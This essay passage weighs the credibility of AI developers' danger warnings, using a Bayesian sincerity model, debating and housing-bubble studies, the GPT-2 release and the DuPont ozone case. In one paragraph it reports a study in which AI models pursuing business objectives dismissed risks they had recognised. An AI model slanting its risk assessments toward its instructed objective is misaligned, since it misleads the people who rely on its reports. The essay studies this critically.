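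The second study had 724 participants, and Young and de-Wit registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants learned what neutral experts had found about a tax policy, saw a newspaper's headline about it, and then saw the same newspaper's headline about a crime policy without any expert evidence. The model's predictions correlated at 0.51 with participants' beliefs about the crime policy, but at only 0.38 with their ratings of the newspaper's expertise and 0.16 with their ratings of how strong its bias was. Young and de-Wit suggest that people find it hard to rate how biased a source is without thinking of a direction. The question about bias also didn't distinguish deliberate bias from sincere bias.

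### A formula for a warning with an unknown motive

A simpler model is enough to separate the effect of sincerity from that of competence. Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, warns that its new model can break into the control system of a typical water plant. Suppose that Larkfield is one of two kinds of source:

- A sincere source warns only if it believes in the danger. It warns with probability *a* if the danger is real and *b* if it is not.
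- A strategic source warns because a warning benefits it, without regard to whether the danger is real. It warns with probability *c* in either case.

Let *s* be the chance, before anyone hears the warning, that Larkfield is sincere. If the danger is real, there are two ways for a warning to come about. Larkfield may be sincere and warn, which has a probability of *sa*, or it may be strategic and warn, which has a probability of (1 − *s*)*c*. The same reasoning with *b* in place of *a* gives the probability of a warning if there is no danger. Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the warning:

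[*sa* + (1 − *s*)*c*] / [*sb* + (1 − *s*)*c*].

This has the same form as Bovens and Hartmann's equation, with the developer's belief replacing the testable consequence. A sincere developer corresponds to a fully reliable instrument because it accurately reports what it believes, but that belief may be false.

Suppose the manager of a water plant starts with a probability of 0.20 that the danger is real and thinks Larkfield equally likely to be sincere or strategic (*s* = 0.5). She expects a sincere developer to warn nine times in ten if the danger is real (*a* = 0.9) and three times in ten if it isn't (*b* = 0.3), and a strategic developer to warn in either case (*c* = 1). The likelihood ratio is then (0.45 + 0.50)/(0.15 + 0.50), or about 1.46. Her odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.37, which is a probability of about 0.27.

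If she then gets perfect proof that Larkfield is sincere, *s* becomes 1, the ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, and her probability rises to 0.43. If she instead gets proof that Larkfield is strategic, *s* becomes 0, the ratio is 1, and her probability returns to 0.20.

The figure for an unknown motive is closer to 0.20 than to 0.43 because the warning gives her reason to doubt Larkfield's sincerity. With these numbers, a sincere developer would warn only 42% of the time across dangerous and harmless cases combined, while a strategic one would always warn. After hearing a warning, she should therefore lower her probability that Larkfield is sincere from 0.50 to about 0.30.

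### The ceiling on what sincerity can add

In this model, proof of sincerity can never raise the likelihood ratio above *a*/*b*. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *s* gives (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *k*), where *k* is (1 − *s*)*c*/*s*. Doubt about the motive adds *k* to both numbers, which moves the ratio towards 1. In the manager's case *k* is 1, so the ratio falls from 0.9/0.3, which is 3, to 1.9/1.3, which is about 1.5. Better evidence of sincerity makes *k* smaller, and perfect evidence reduces it to 0, but even then the manager's ratio is only 3.

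Since *a* is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*b*. A developer with *b* = 0.3 that never missed a real danger would raise the manager's probability from 0.20 to only 0.45. Reaching 0.90 would take a ratio of 36. If *a* is 0.9, the developer must raise a false alarm in no more than one of every forty harmless cases.

*b* therefore matters a great deal, and it may be high even for an honest developer, for instance if its tests exaggerate what a model can do. Here is the same calculation with two higher values of *b* and everything else unchanged.

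| Chance that a sincere developer warns of a danger that isn't real (*b*) | Motive unknown | Proof of sincerity | Proof of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At *b* = 0.6, perfect proof of sincerity raises the manager's probability that the danger is real only to 0.27, about where it stood at *b* = 0.3 when she knew nothing about the motive. At *b* = 0.9, a sincere developer warns just as often whether or not the danger is real, so its warning is no stronger evidence than a strategic one, and proof of sincerity such as leaked internal messages would not help her judge the claim.

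The ceiling applies to the likelihood ratio, not the final probability, which also depends on the reader's initial probability. With a ratio of 3, a reader who starts at 0.01 ends at about 0.03, and one who starts at 0.50 ends at 0.75. Both might accept that Dario Amodei sincerely believes his warnings and agree about how competent he is, but still disagree widely about the danger.

### What proof of strategy does

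A critic who shows that a developer would have issued its warning whether or not the danger was real removes one reason to believe in the danger. The manager's estimate then drops from 0.27 back to 0.20, its value before Larkfield spoke. It doesn't fall to zero, because her original estimate rested on other things, such as what she knew about the plant's software. A company's profit motive is therefore not enough to show that the danger is a fiction, which would take evidence that the formula doesn't include.

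Critics sometimes have such evidence. Suppose a leaked memo shows that Larkfield's press office wrote the warning before the engineers had tested anything. That proves strategy in the formula's sense, and the manager's probability returns to 0.20. But if the memo shows that the executives had looked at the results and concluded that the model could not break in, she has learned what they believe. Assuming their beliefs follow the facts as well as a sincere developer's do, they had a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion if the danger was real and a 70% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/7, so her probability falls to about 0.03.

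Distrust counts against a claim in the trustworthiness-and-expertise model because liars in that model say the opposite of what they believe. Most accusations of strategic alarm allege only that the companies would warn of danger whatever they believed, because warnings bring in investors or favourable rules. The stronger accusation, that the companies privately believe the danger is not real, counts more against the claim, but only if the companies are competent to judge it. A critic cannot consistently treat the companies' private doubts as decisive and also hold that they do not understand the danger.

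A developer's interests also matter in the formula because they affect *c*. If a strategic developer benefits from alarm, it will warn, and *c* is high. If it would usually do better by reassuring its customers, *c* is low and a warning goes against its expected bias, like the testimony that participants found more persuasive in Young and de-Wit's first study. With *c* at 0.1 instead of 1, the manager's probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.38 on hearing the warning, before any test of Larkfield's sincerity. Proof of sincerity would then add only five more percentage points. People who think talk of extinction is good for business can therefore learn more from a sincerity test than people who think it is bad for business.

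### When sincerity depends on the danger

The formula assumes that *s* is the same whether or not the danger is real. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, think this kind of assumption is reasonable for ordinary claims because, for example, whether vaccines cause autism doesn't affect the character of the person talking about them. They allow exceptions, such as the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias, which would make human sources less reliable if it were true.

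A danger claim by a developer could be another exception, because the developer works with the system it is warning about. A frightening test result might lead a cynical company to speak only when it means it. Suppose Larkfield has a 0.70 chance of being sincere if the danger is real and a 0.45 chance if it isn't. For a manager who starts with a 0.20 probability that the danger is real, Larkfield's overall chance of being sincere is still 0.50. Proof of sincerity is then itself evidence of danger, with a ratio of 0.70/0.45. Multiplying this by the earlier ratio of 3 gives about 4.7, which raises her probability that the danger is real to 0.54.

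So the ceiling of *a*/*b* doesn't hold in every possible case. Going above it, however, requires an argument that the danger makes developers more sincere, and showing that a particular developer is sincere doesn't establish that. A real danger could instead attract opportunists who hope to profit from the alarm, in which case proof of sincerity would be worth less than *a*/*b*.

### Repeated warnings

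One common test of sincerity is whether a developer says the same thing year after year. In the formula, repetition helps only if a strategic source would be likely to change its story. Suppose a strategic Larkfield would decide afresh each year whether to warn, with a probability of 0.5, while a sincere one would keep reporting the same belief. One warning would raise the manager's probability for the claim to 0.30, and five in a row would raise it to 0.41. No number of warnings would raise it above 0.43, because they all report a single belief. If raising alarm benefits a strategic developer every year, it will warn every year too, and the manager will learn no more from the fifth warning than from the first.

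A warning about a second danger doesn't always make the underlying claim more probable. Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive report from the same source, about a different consequence of the same hypothesis, can make the hypothesis less probable than it was after the first. This happens most readily when the source probably isn't reliable, an unreliable source tends to give positive reports, and each consequence is unlikely even if the hypothesis is true.

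Suppose the question is whether the whole new generation of AI models is dangerous, and Larkfield warns first about water plants and then about banks. A sincere developer would come to believe in each danger with probability 0.3 if the generation is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't, while a strategic one would warn of both regardless. If Larkfield is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, the first warning raises the manager's probability that the generation is dangerous from 0.20 to 0.23, but the second lowers it to 0.21. It falls because the second warning makes it more likely that Larkfield is strategic and would have given both warnings anyway.

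With proof of sincerity, the two warnings would have a combined likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise her probability to 0.69. This holds only if Larkfield reached its two beliefs separately, so that an error about water plants would not lead it into an error about banks. If both beliefs came from the same exaggerated idea of what AI can do, the second warning would add much less.

### Not knowing how competent the source is

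The manager had exact values for *a* and *b*, which nobody has for a real developer. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and she thinks *b* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. She should average the two values of *b*, which gives an overall probability of 0.6 for a false warning. The ratio for a sincere warning is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises her probability to 0.27. If she instead averaged the ratios for the two cases, 3 and 1, she would get 2 and wrongly arrive at 0.33. The correct figure is lower because a warning is more likely to come from a developer that is easily alarmed.

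Listening to Larkfield for longer, and trusting it more whenever it says something she already finds plausible, may not tell her how competent it is. Merdes and colleagues tested this strategy in computer simulations. Their simulated agents received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief in a claim and their trust in the source after each report. The researchers compared two versions of the strategy, one based on Bovens and Hartmann's model and one on a model by Erik Olsson, with an agent that never revised its trust. When the agents started with no useful knowledge about the claim, those that revised their trust were hardly more accurate than the one that didn't. None of the agents detected a source that lied systematically.

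Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem when there is no relevant record of a source's past predictions and their outcomes. Pregnancy tests have such a record because people eventually find out who was pregnant. AI developers have one for some modest claims, such as whether a model could pass a given test, but not for claims about a takeover of the internet or human extinction. Better evidence of sincerity doesn't fill this gap, because it changes only *s*, not *a* or *b*.

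Even a record of false warnings would not show whether a developer had been honest. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) studies insiders and financial gurus whose private information is good but imperfect. Because an honest guru sometimes makes mistakes, a dishonest one can pass off lies as mistakes and manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out. Similarly, a developer whose warning proves false may have lied, or may have been sincere with a high *b*.

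### Whom a costly test selects

So far, a sincerity test has affected only *s*. A test that demands a sacrifice may also change *a* and *b*, because the people who pass it are the most convinced, and they may not have the best judgment.

Suppose half of a group of sincere researchers are careful and half are easily alarmed. These invented figures show how often they would warn the public, which is a small sacrifice, and how often they would resign and give up a fortune.

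| | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Resigns if the danger is real | Resigns if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful researcher | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Easily alarmed researcher | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

On average, the researchers warn as often as the sincere developer did in the first example, so a warning from one of them has a ratio of 3 and raises the manager's probability of danger from 0.20 to 0.43. A resignation has a ratio of 0.30/0.13, or about 2.3, and raises it from 0.20 to only 0.37. The resignation is weaker evidence of the danger than the warning, even though it takes a greater sacrifice and everyone in the example is sincere.

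This is surprising because, for each kind of researcher, resigning is at least as informative as warning. The ratio rises from 8 to 10 for careful researchers and is 2 either way for easily alarmed ones. But most researchers who resign are easily alarmed, and an outsider who sees only the resignation can't tell which kind has left.

Different figures would reverse the result. If careful researchers resigned half the time when the danger was real and one time in twenty when it wasn't, a resignation would have a ratio of about 3.3 and would raise the manager's probability to 0.45. If she also knew that the person leaving was careful, the ratio of 10 from the table would raise it to 0.71. The money that Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo were willing to lose when they left their companies is good evidence of how strongly they felt. But to judge how much their alarm should raise anyone else's,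 we would need to know how often they had been alarmed before and how often they had been right.

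## How a sincere warning can be wrong

Sincere people can raise a false alarm in at least three ways. They may make an honest mistake when they test a system or predict its effects. They may, without noticing, reach an alarming conclusion partly because it is useful to them. Or they may interpret the evidence through beliefs they already held, having joined the company because its founders shared those beliefs. Each of these raises the false-alarm rate, *b* in the formula, and a sincerity test would detect none of them, because the people who give the warning believe it.

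### Honest mistakes and GPT-2

A sincere developer can be wrong because its tests were faulty, like the ones the invented developer Larkfield ran on water plants without alarms. It can also draw wrong predictions from correct results. For example, a developer may know exactly what its model can do and still misjudge who will want to use it, and for what.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. The warning was fairly modest, as OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who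 both later moved to Anthropic, helped write the post, as did Miles Brundage, who became OpenAI's head of policy research.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that this gave the company time to analyse the risks and benefits between releases. When OpenAI published the full model, nine months after the announcement, it reported evidence for some of its concerns. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, slightly higher than the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that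 it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do, but the wave of misuse it feared had not visibly arrived. Its experience with the next model, GPT-3, is a clearer example of mistaken extrapolation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often "in different forms than we feared most". The company had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It limited the length of the model's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

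OpenAI would have passed a sincerity test on disinformation. It built its monitoring around the danger it had described, at some expense and inconvenience to customers. This showed that it took the danger seriously, but didn't make its prediction any more accurate.

The GPT-2 episode provides very little evidence about OpenAI’s motives. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that many academic researchers called the warning overblown or disingenuous, and that some critics suspected a publicity stunt. Others defended the decision at the time, as in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show who was right about the motive, because a company could have withheld the model out of worry or for publicity, and the model would have been just as useful to spammers.

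Even people who were at OpenAI at the time disagree about why it was cautious over GPT-2. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) attributes the company's "outsized caution" to its former belief that AI would become powerful in one sudden jump. Brundage, who had left by then, replied that none of the caution rested on that belief. He said that the company had released the model in stages and learned from each one, and that many security experts had thanked it.

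It is also unclear whether the alarm was false or only early. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's reflection that someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that if people respond only to the effects of fast-growing technology they can already see, they will respond too late. He may be right, but the defence that a warning was early needs a limit, because if a forecaster can call every failed warning premature, nobody can ever count a false alarm against her.

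### Motivated reasoning and the debating experiments

People who want to reach a particular conclusion rarely feel that they are cheating. Because they look at evidence and weigh arguments, they keep what the psychologist Ziva Kunda called an "illusion of objectivity" in a 1990 account that *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) summarises. A chief executive who has reasoned her way to a convenient fear will express the same fear in her private messages and may make sacrifices because of it.

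Motivated reasoning is hard to measure outside a laboratory because people usually choose which side to argue. A lobbyist who believes in her cause may have believed in it before anyone paid her. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) avoided this problem by studying international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. It surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, two in person and two online, covering 19 motions. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and filled in a survey just before they spoke.

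One motion expressed regret that the European Union had introduced free movement. In the survey, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. A figure above 35% would help the side that supported the motion. The debaters could win money, and they had the best chance of winning if they stated the probability they really believed.

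The debaters still leaned towards the facts that suited them. On average, the two sides' probabilities for such statements differed by 7.2 percentage points. They also differed by 5.9 points on how likely teams supporting the motion were to win most of the debates on it, not counting the debater's own. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied. Before the debate, the debaters' side had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't reliably narrow any of the gaps.

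In the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize for an accurate answer between €5 and €50. The gap in factual beliefs was about 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but the fall was not statistically significant. The larger prize did not eliminate the bias, but the estimates are imprecise, so it may have had a moderate effect that the study could not detect.

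The payments work as a small sincerity test, because if the debaters were only playing their part, they gave up money to do it. At the higher prize, debaters had a 65.3% chance of winning, compared with 69.3% for adjudicators, who had no side to defend. That difference cost each debater an expected €2. The debaters were willing to bet on their answers, but the side they had drawn had made those answers worse.

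The 7.2 points are the gap between two sides that moved about equally far in opposite directions, so the average debater shifted by less than four points. A shift that small would not by itself make a calm engineer frightened. But the debaters had prepared for only 15 minutes and knew their side had been assigned at random, while an AI company's staff may defend one position for years. Most of the effect on factual beliefs lasted until the next day, but Schwardmann and colleagues could not follow the debaters after the tournaments and leave the effect of long-lasting goals to future research.

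Debaters with more experience than most had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 among the others, but their confidence was just as biased. Part of the reason is that debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and did not correct for this uneven search. The same could happen at Larkfield. Engineers whose job is to find ways into a water plant will find more of them than engineers whose job is to get the model approved for sale, and each group may honestly report what it concludes from its own list.

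### Mortgage managers and their own homes

The debaters had only a little money at stake. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied people who had bet much more. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, which helped drive up US house prices. Prices across 20 metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later suspected that the bankers had seen the crash coming and kept selling.

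Cheng and colleagues reasoned that bankers who expected a crash would have protected their own homes. They selected 400 mid-level managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the mortgage securities industry's main conference in 2006. They used public records to trace every home the managers bought or sold between 2000 and 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The analysts worked at similar financial firms and also received large bonuses in the boom, which helps rule out the possibility that any difference between the two groups arose because the managers had more to spend.

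The managers showed no sign of knowing better. They were no more likely than the other groups to sell homes in 2004–2006. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, against 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and multiple-home ownership, the difference was statistically significant for the analysts but not for the lawyers. Over the whole period the managers' housing investments returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts', partly because the managers timed their trades badly. Managers at firms that sold the securities did worse than those at firms that bought them.

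The study has several limits, most of which Cheng and colleagues point out. Some managers may have bet against housing through investments the researchers could not see, although this was difficult. The managers were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so their home purchases don't show what they thought of the riskiest mortgages. Emails unearthed in lawsuits show that some people in the business called securities backed by those mortgages garbage. The study also doesn't establish why the managers missed the bubble. Their jobs may have made them optimistic, optimists may have chosen those jobs, or the available information may not have been enough for anyone to recognise a bubble.

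Even so, the managers passed a much harder sincerity test than most AI executives have faced. They staked their own houses on their belief in the market, and they were wrong. However, they sincerely underestimated the danger. The study therefore shows that people close to a product can be badly mistaken about it at their own expense, but it gives no reason to think that they usually exaggerate the danger.

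### Ideology and who joins the company

Some people hold a mistaken belief that doesn't benefit them personally. It may be part of an ideology, a connected set of beliefs through which a group interprets new events. Someone convinced that powerful AI will escape human control may read an ambiguous test result as an early sign of it, while someone who thinks AI is an ordinary tool may read the same result as a software bug. Ideological believers tend to do very well on sincerity tests because they say the same thing for decades, in private as well as in public, and some give up a great deal for it.

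Selection can concentrate such beliefs in a few companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding each of the three leading AI companies. Clark writes in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy because they are convinced that badly managed AI could literally end the world. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that safety researchers answered differently from academics and engineers. For example, they agreed more with the claim that advanced AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, though the difference was only about a third of a standard deviation. The survey can't show whether safety research makes people more worried or worried people go into safety research.

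Suppose a thousand engineers look at the same early findings about AI. If the danger is real, 300 become alarmed, and if it isn't, 100 do. The founders of Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, are alarmed themselves and hire 50 engineers, all from the alarmed group. An outsider who read every private message at Larkfield would find 50 sincerely worried engineers whether or not the danger was real, because their agreement reflects how Larkfield recruits. To learn about the danger, he would need to know how many of the original thousand became alarmed.

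The 50 may still be right. In the example, engineers are three times as likely to become alarmed if the danger is real, and those who joined Larkfield may since have seen results that nobody outside has. If those results give them better reasons for their fear, they can show them to people. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic's staff "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone is evidence of the staff's sincerity, but a company that attracts people with that fear would be full of earnest believers whether or not the danger was real.

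Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks something similar has happened across the industry. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told a conference audience that AI companies hire the same engineers from one another and chase the same benchmarks, which produces a monoculture built on "a bit of a delusion". He meant the belief that larger language models will lead to superintelligence. Both the hopeful and the fearful at these companies tend to share that belief. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. LeCun dismissed the resulting concern as "BS from self-delusion", NewsX reports.

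On another occasion, according to The Decoder, LeCun accused Dario Amodei of intellectual dishonesty. Proof that Amodei means what he says would largely answer that accusation. It would not answer the charge of self-delusion, which assumes that the people at Anthropic believe what they say. Anthropic can answer that charge only by showing the security flaws.

### Andrew Ng on the psychology of alarm

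In the account of Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, strategic alarm can become sincere. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, he asks why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, which he regards as closer to science fiction than to science. He begins with direct incentives. Like the critics of 2026, he mentions investor interest and regulation that burdens competitors. He adds that fear lets people present themselves as saviours and creates customers for businesses that help others comply with new rules.

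In his letter, Ng says he has seen people begin with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. Commitment and consistency bias, the feeling that one must stick to what one has said before, then leads some of them to continue. If he is right, a long, consistent record of warnings is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because people who have given warnings feel pressure to keep giving them. The record might still be good evidence of sincerity, since people may come to believe what they keep repeating.

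Ng's account rests on his own observations, and he doesn't report how many of the people he knows followed this path or how many became worried first and won attention later. The same mechanism would also affect a researcher who wins applause for calling fears of AI overblown. She has the same reasons to repeat herself and grow more confident, and so does an advocate of open-source AI, a cause Ng openly supports.

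Ng is cautious about applying the account to individuals. He writes that the motives behind any person's actions are "hard to guess", and that he prefers to discuss a policy's effects when he argues about it. Critics who cite his letter against a particular executive are therefore using it in a way he advises against.

### Would developers err towards too little alarm?

The obvious objection is that AI developers make their money by selling AI, which gives them a strong motive to believe it is safe. Motivated reasoning, if it affects them, should therefore make them too relaxed about the dangers. The mortgage managers were too relaxed, and other evidence also supports the objection.

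*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the structured arguments that developers write to show that a system is safe enough to use. It treats writing these arguments as motivated reasoning, because the developer's task is to make the strongest possible argument for safety. For instance, a developer who already believes that a model is harmless might test the model's hacking ability on tasks unlikely to reveal it. The developer would report the results truthfully, but the conclusion would still be too reassuring.

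*The Profit Alignment Problem* found a similar pattern in AI models instructed to pursue business objectives. The models identified the same risks in the same evidence but found reasons to dismiss them, even when their instructions warned of the consequences of missing a real risk. They also judged the situation's severity differently depending on the objective. The study tested language models rather than managers, so the result is at most suggestive about people.

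Selection can work in this direction too, because if the most worried people leave a company, those who remain will be calmer on average, whatever the founders believed. Nolan reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Brundage feared that OpenAI had begun to treat concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

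The objection is persuasive for products already on sale, but less so for claims about AI in general or about systems that are still years away. A developer can find it useful to believe that AI will soon be dangerously powerful, because that would make its work important and its caution valuable, while also believing that its current model is safe enough to sell. Both beliefs may be exaggerated. Larkfield could sincerely overstate what its models will do in three years and understate the harm this year's model can do to a water plant.

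How much weight a warning deserves depends on the direction of the developer's bias. If developers tend to be complacent about a kind of danger, their rare warnings about it deserve extra weight and their reassurances less. If they tend to be alarmist, the opposite is true.

To learn whether developers overstate or understate danger on balance, researchers would have to count both false alarms and missed dangers. The warning about GPT-2 may have been a false alarm, but any cautious company would look hysterical if researchers counted only its false alarms, or reckless if they counted only its accidents. A fair record would list each developer's warnings and reassurances, with dates and definite thresholds, and compare them with later incidents and outside tests. These tests could include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task.

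Researchers could also use random assignment, like the debating tournaments. They might give engineers the logs of a safety test and tell a random half that the model was their own company's and the other half that it was a competitor's. If engineers found the same logs less worrying when they thought the model was their own company's, that would be evidence of complacency about their own products. To separate the effect of who takes the job from the effect of doing it, researchers could ask new recruits for their views before they started work and again each year, and put the same questions to people who had turned down an offer. A recruit who grew more worried might have persuaded himself or learned something, so the questions would need checkable answers.

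Perhaps the most direct method would be to pay a developer's staff, and outsiders with similar skills and access to the same information, to predict the results of dangerous-capability tests before anyone ran them. If the outsiders' predictions were usually about right, staff who usually predicted more dangerous results than the tests produced would be too alarmed, and staff who predicted less dangerous ones would be too relaxed. The answer might differ by company and kind of danger. It would also cover only predictions that people can check fairly soon, so engineers who overestimate next month's hacking score could still be underestimating what AI will do in ten years.

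## How a self-interested warning can be right

Some critics of AI companies reason from a developer's profit to the falsehood of its warning. Written out for Larkfield, the invented developer that warns about water plants, the argument is:

1. Larkfield gains if people believe its warning.
2. A company that gains from a warning will issue it whether or not the danger is real.
3. Larkfield would therefore have issued this warning whether or not the danger was real.
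4. Therefore the danger is not real.

Whether Larkfield gains is a question of fact, and the answer may be mixed. A warning might impress investors but frighten off the water companies that were about to buy the model. A company also won't issue just any warning it could gain from, because a false one can cost more than it earns if outsiders find out.

But even if both premises are true of Larkfield, the conclusion doesn't follow. If Larkfield would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning doesn't help anyone tell whether it is. To conclude that the danger isn't real, a critic also has to assume that anything people would say regardless of the facts is false. That assumption is wrong. House fires do kill people, even though a smoke alarm manufacturer would probably tell customers so whatever the statistics showed.

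The argument can also contradict itself. Suppose a competitor that wants to sell its own model to water companies announces that no AI can break into their plants. The competitor gains as much from this reassurance as Larkfield gains from its warning. If a claim were false whenever its maker gained from it, both claims would be false, and the danger would be both real and not real.

A more careful critic might conclude only that the danger is probably not real. That could be reasonable, but the critic would need evidence that most such warnings from companies that stood to gain have turned out to be false.

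### The genetic fallacy and the circumstantial ad hominem

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but the structure was right, and other chemists accepted it because it explained their results.

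An ad hominem argument answers a claim by attacking the person who makes it. The circumstantial kind suggests that the person makes the claim because of their situation, such as a job or an investment. For example, someone might respond to Larkfield's test results by saying that the chief executive owns shares in the company.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's website, they write that questions about executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". Whether it is profitable to discuss the danger doesn't affect whether the danger is real. They concede that we can learn "a little about how much to trust the CEOs" from the profit. But anyone who wants to know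 about the danger has to study the technology, for example by asking whether it is possible to create an AI that would stay friendly after it surpassed human intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that researchers with no corporate incentives, including themselves, were warning about AI before these companies existed. They add that Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but left this out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023. If so, he played down the danger in front of the people who could have regulated his competitors, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of alarm. These are good replies to the charge that companies invented the danger, but they don't show that the danger is real. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably agree, since they beg readers to judge the arguments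 themselves.

A company's motives don't settle whether its warning is true, but they matter in two ways. First, they can affect how its machines behave, because a developer in a hurry to make money may train and test them carelessly. In that case the profit motive is a reason to expect more danger. Second, when a reader has only the company's word to go on, its motives affect how much the reader can learn from what it says, even though they don't change what the machine would do.

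### DuPont and the ozone layer

For decades, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and many spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, eventually supported limits on CFCs while developing more profitable substitutes.

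Some sceptics claimed that chemical companies had contrived the ozone theory to sell substitutes as their patents expired, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). *Ozone 'depletion' a DuPont manipulation*, a reader's letter in the Thai newspaper The Nation (2018), still called the theory a "scientific fraud" that DuPont promoted because its patent on Freon, its brand of CFCs, was ending.

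The dates don't fit this story. DuPont spent most of the twelve years after Molina and Rowland's warning arguing against restrictions on CFCs. It promised in 1975 to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also told Congress that it was safe to wait two or three years for better science. General Motors had patented CFCs by about 1929, and US patents then lasted 17 years, so the original patents had expired by about 1950. Later patents may have lasted longer, but DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, that patent expiry had not influenced their decision.

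DuPont's research budget is also hard to explain if the company was promoting a scare to sell substitutes. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. It withdrew funding in the early 1980s, when new scientific reports had lowered estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration had little interest in regulation. Without regulation, customers could still buy CFCs and would not pay more for a substitute.

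DuPont changed its position in 1986, a year after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In June, two of its scientists began to model what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September, DuPont announced that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" and supported an international agreement. It still saw no immediate hazard at current levels. It thought industry could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years, given the right incentives.

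DuPont also had a profit motive. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that the two main CFCs had earned the company little since the late 1970s. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, in a market with fewer competitors. That market would exist only if governments created it. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough, and Falkner writes that many observers thought DuPont was gambling on its technological strength.

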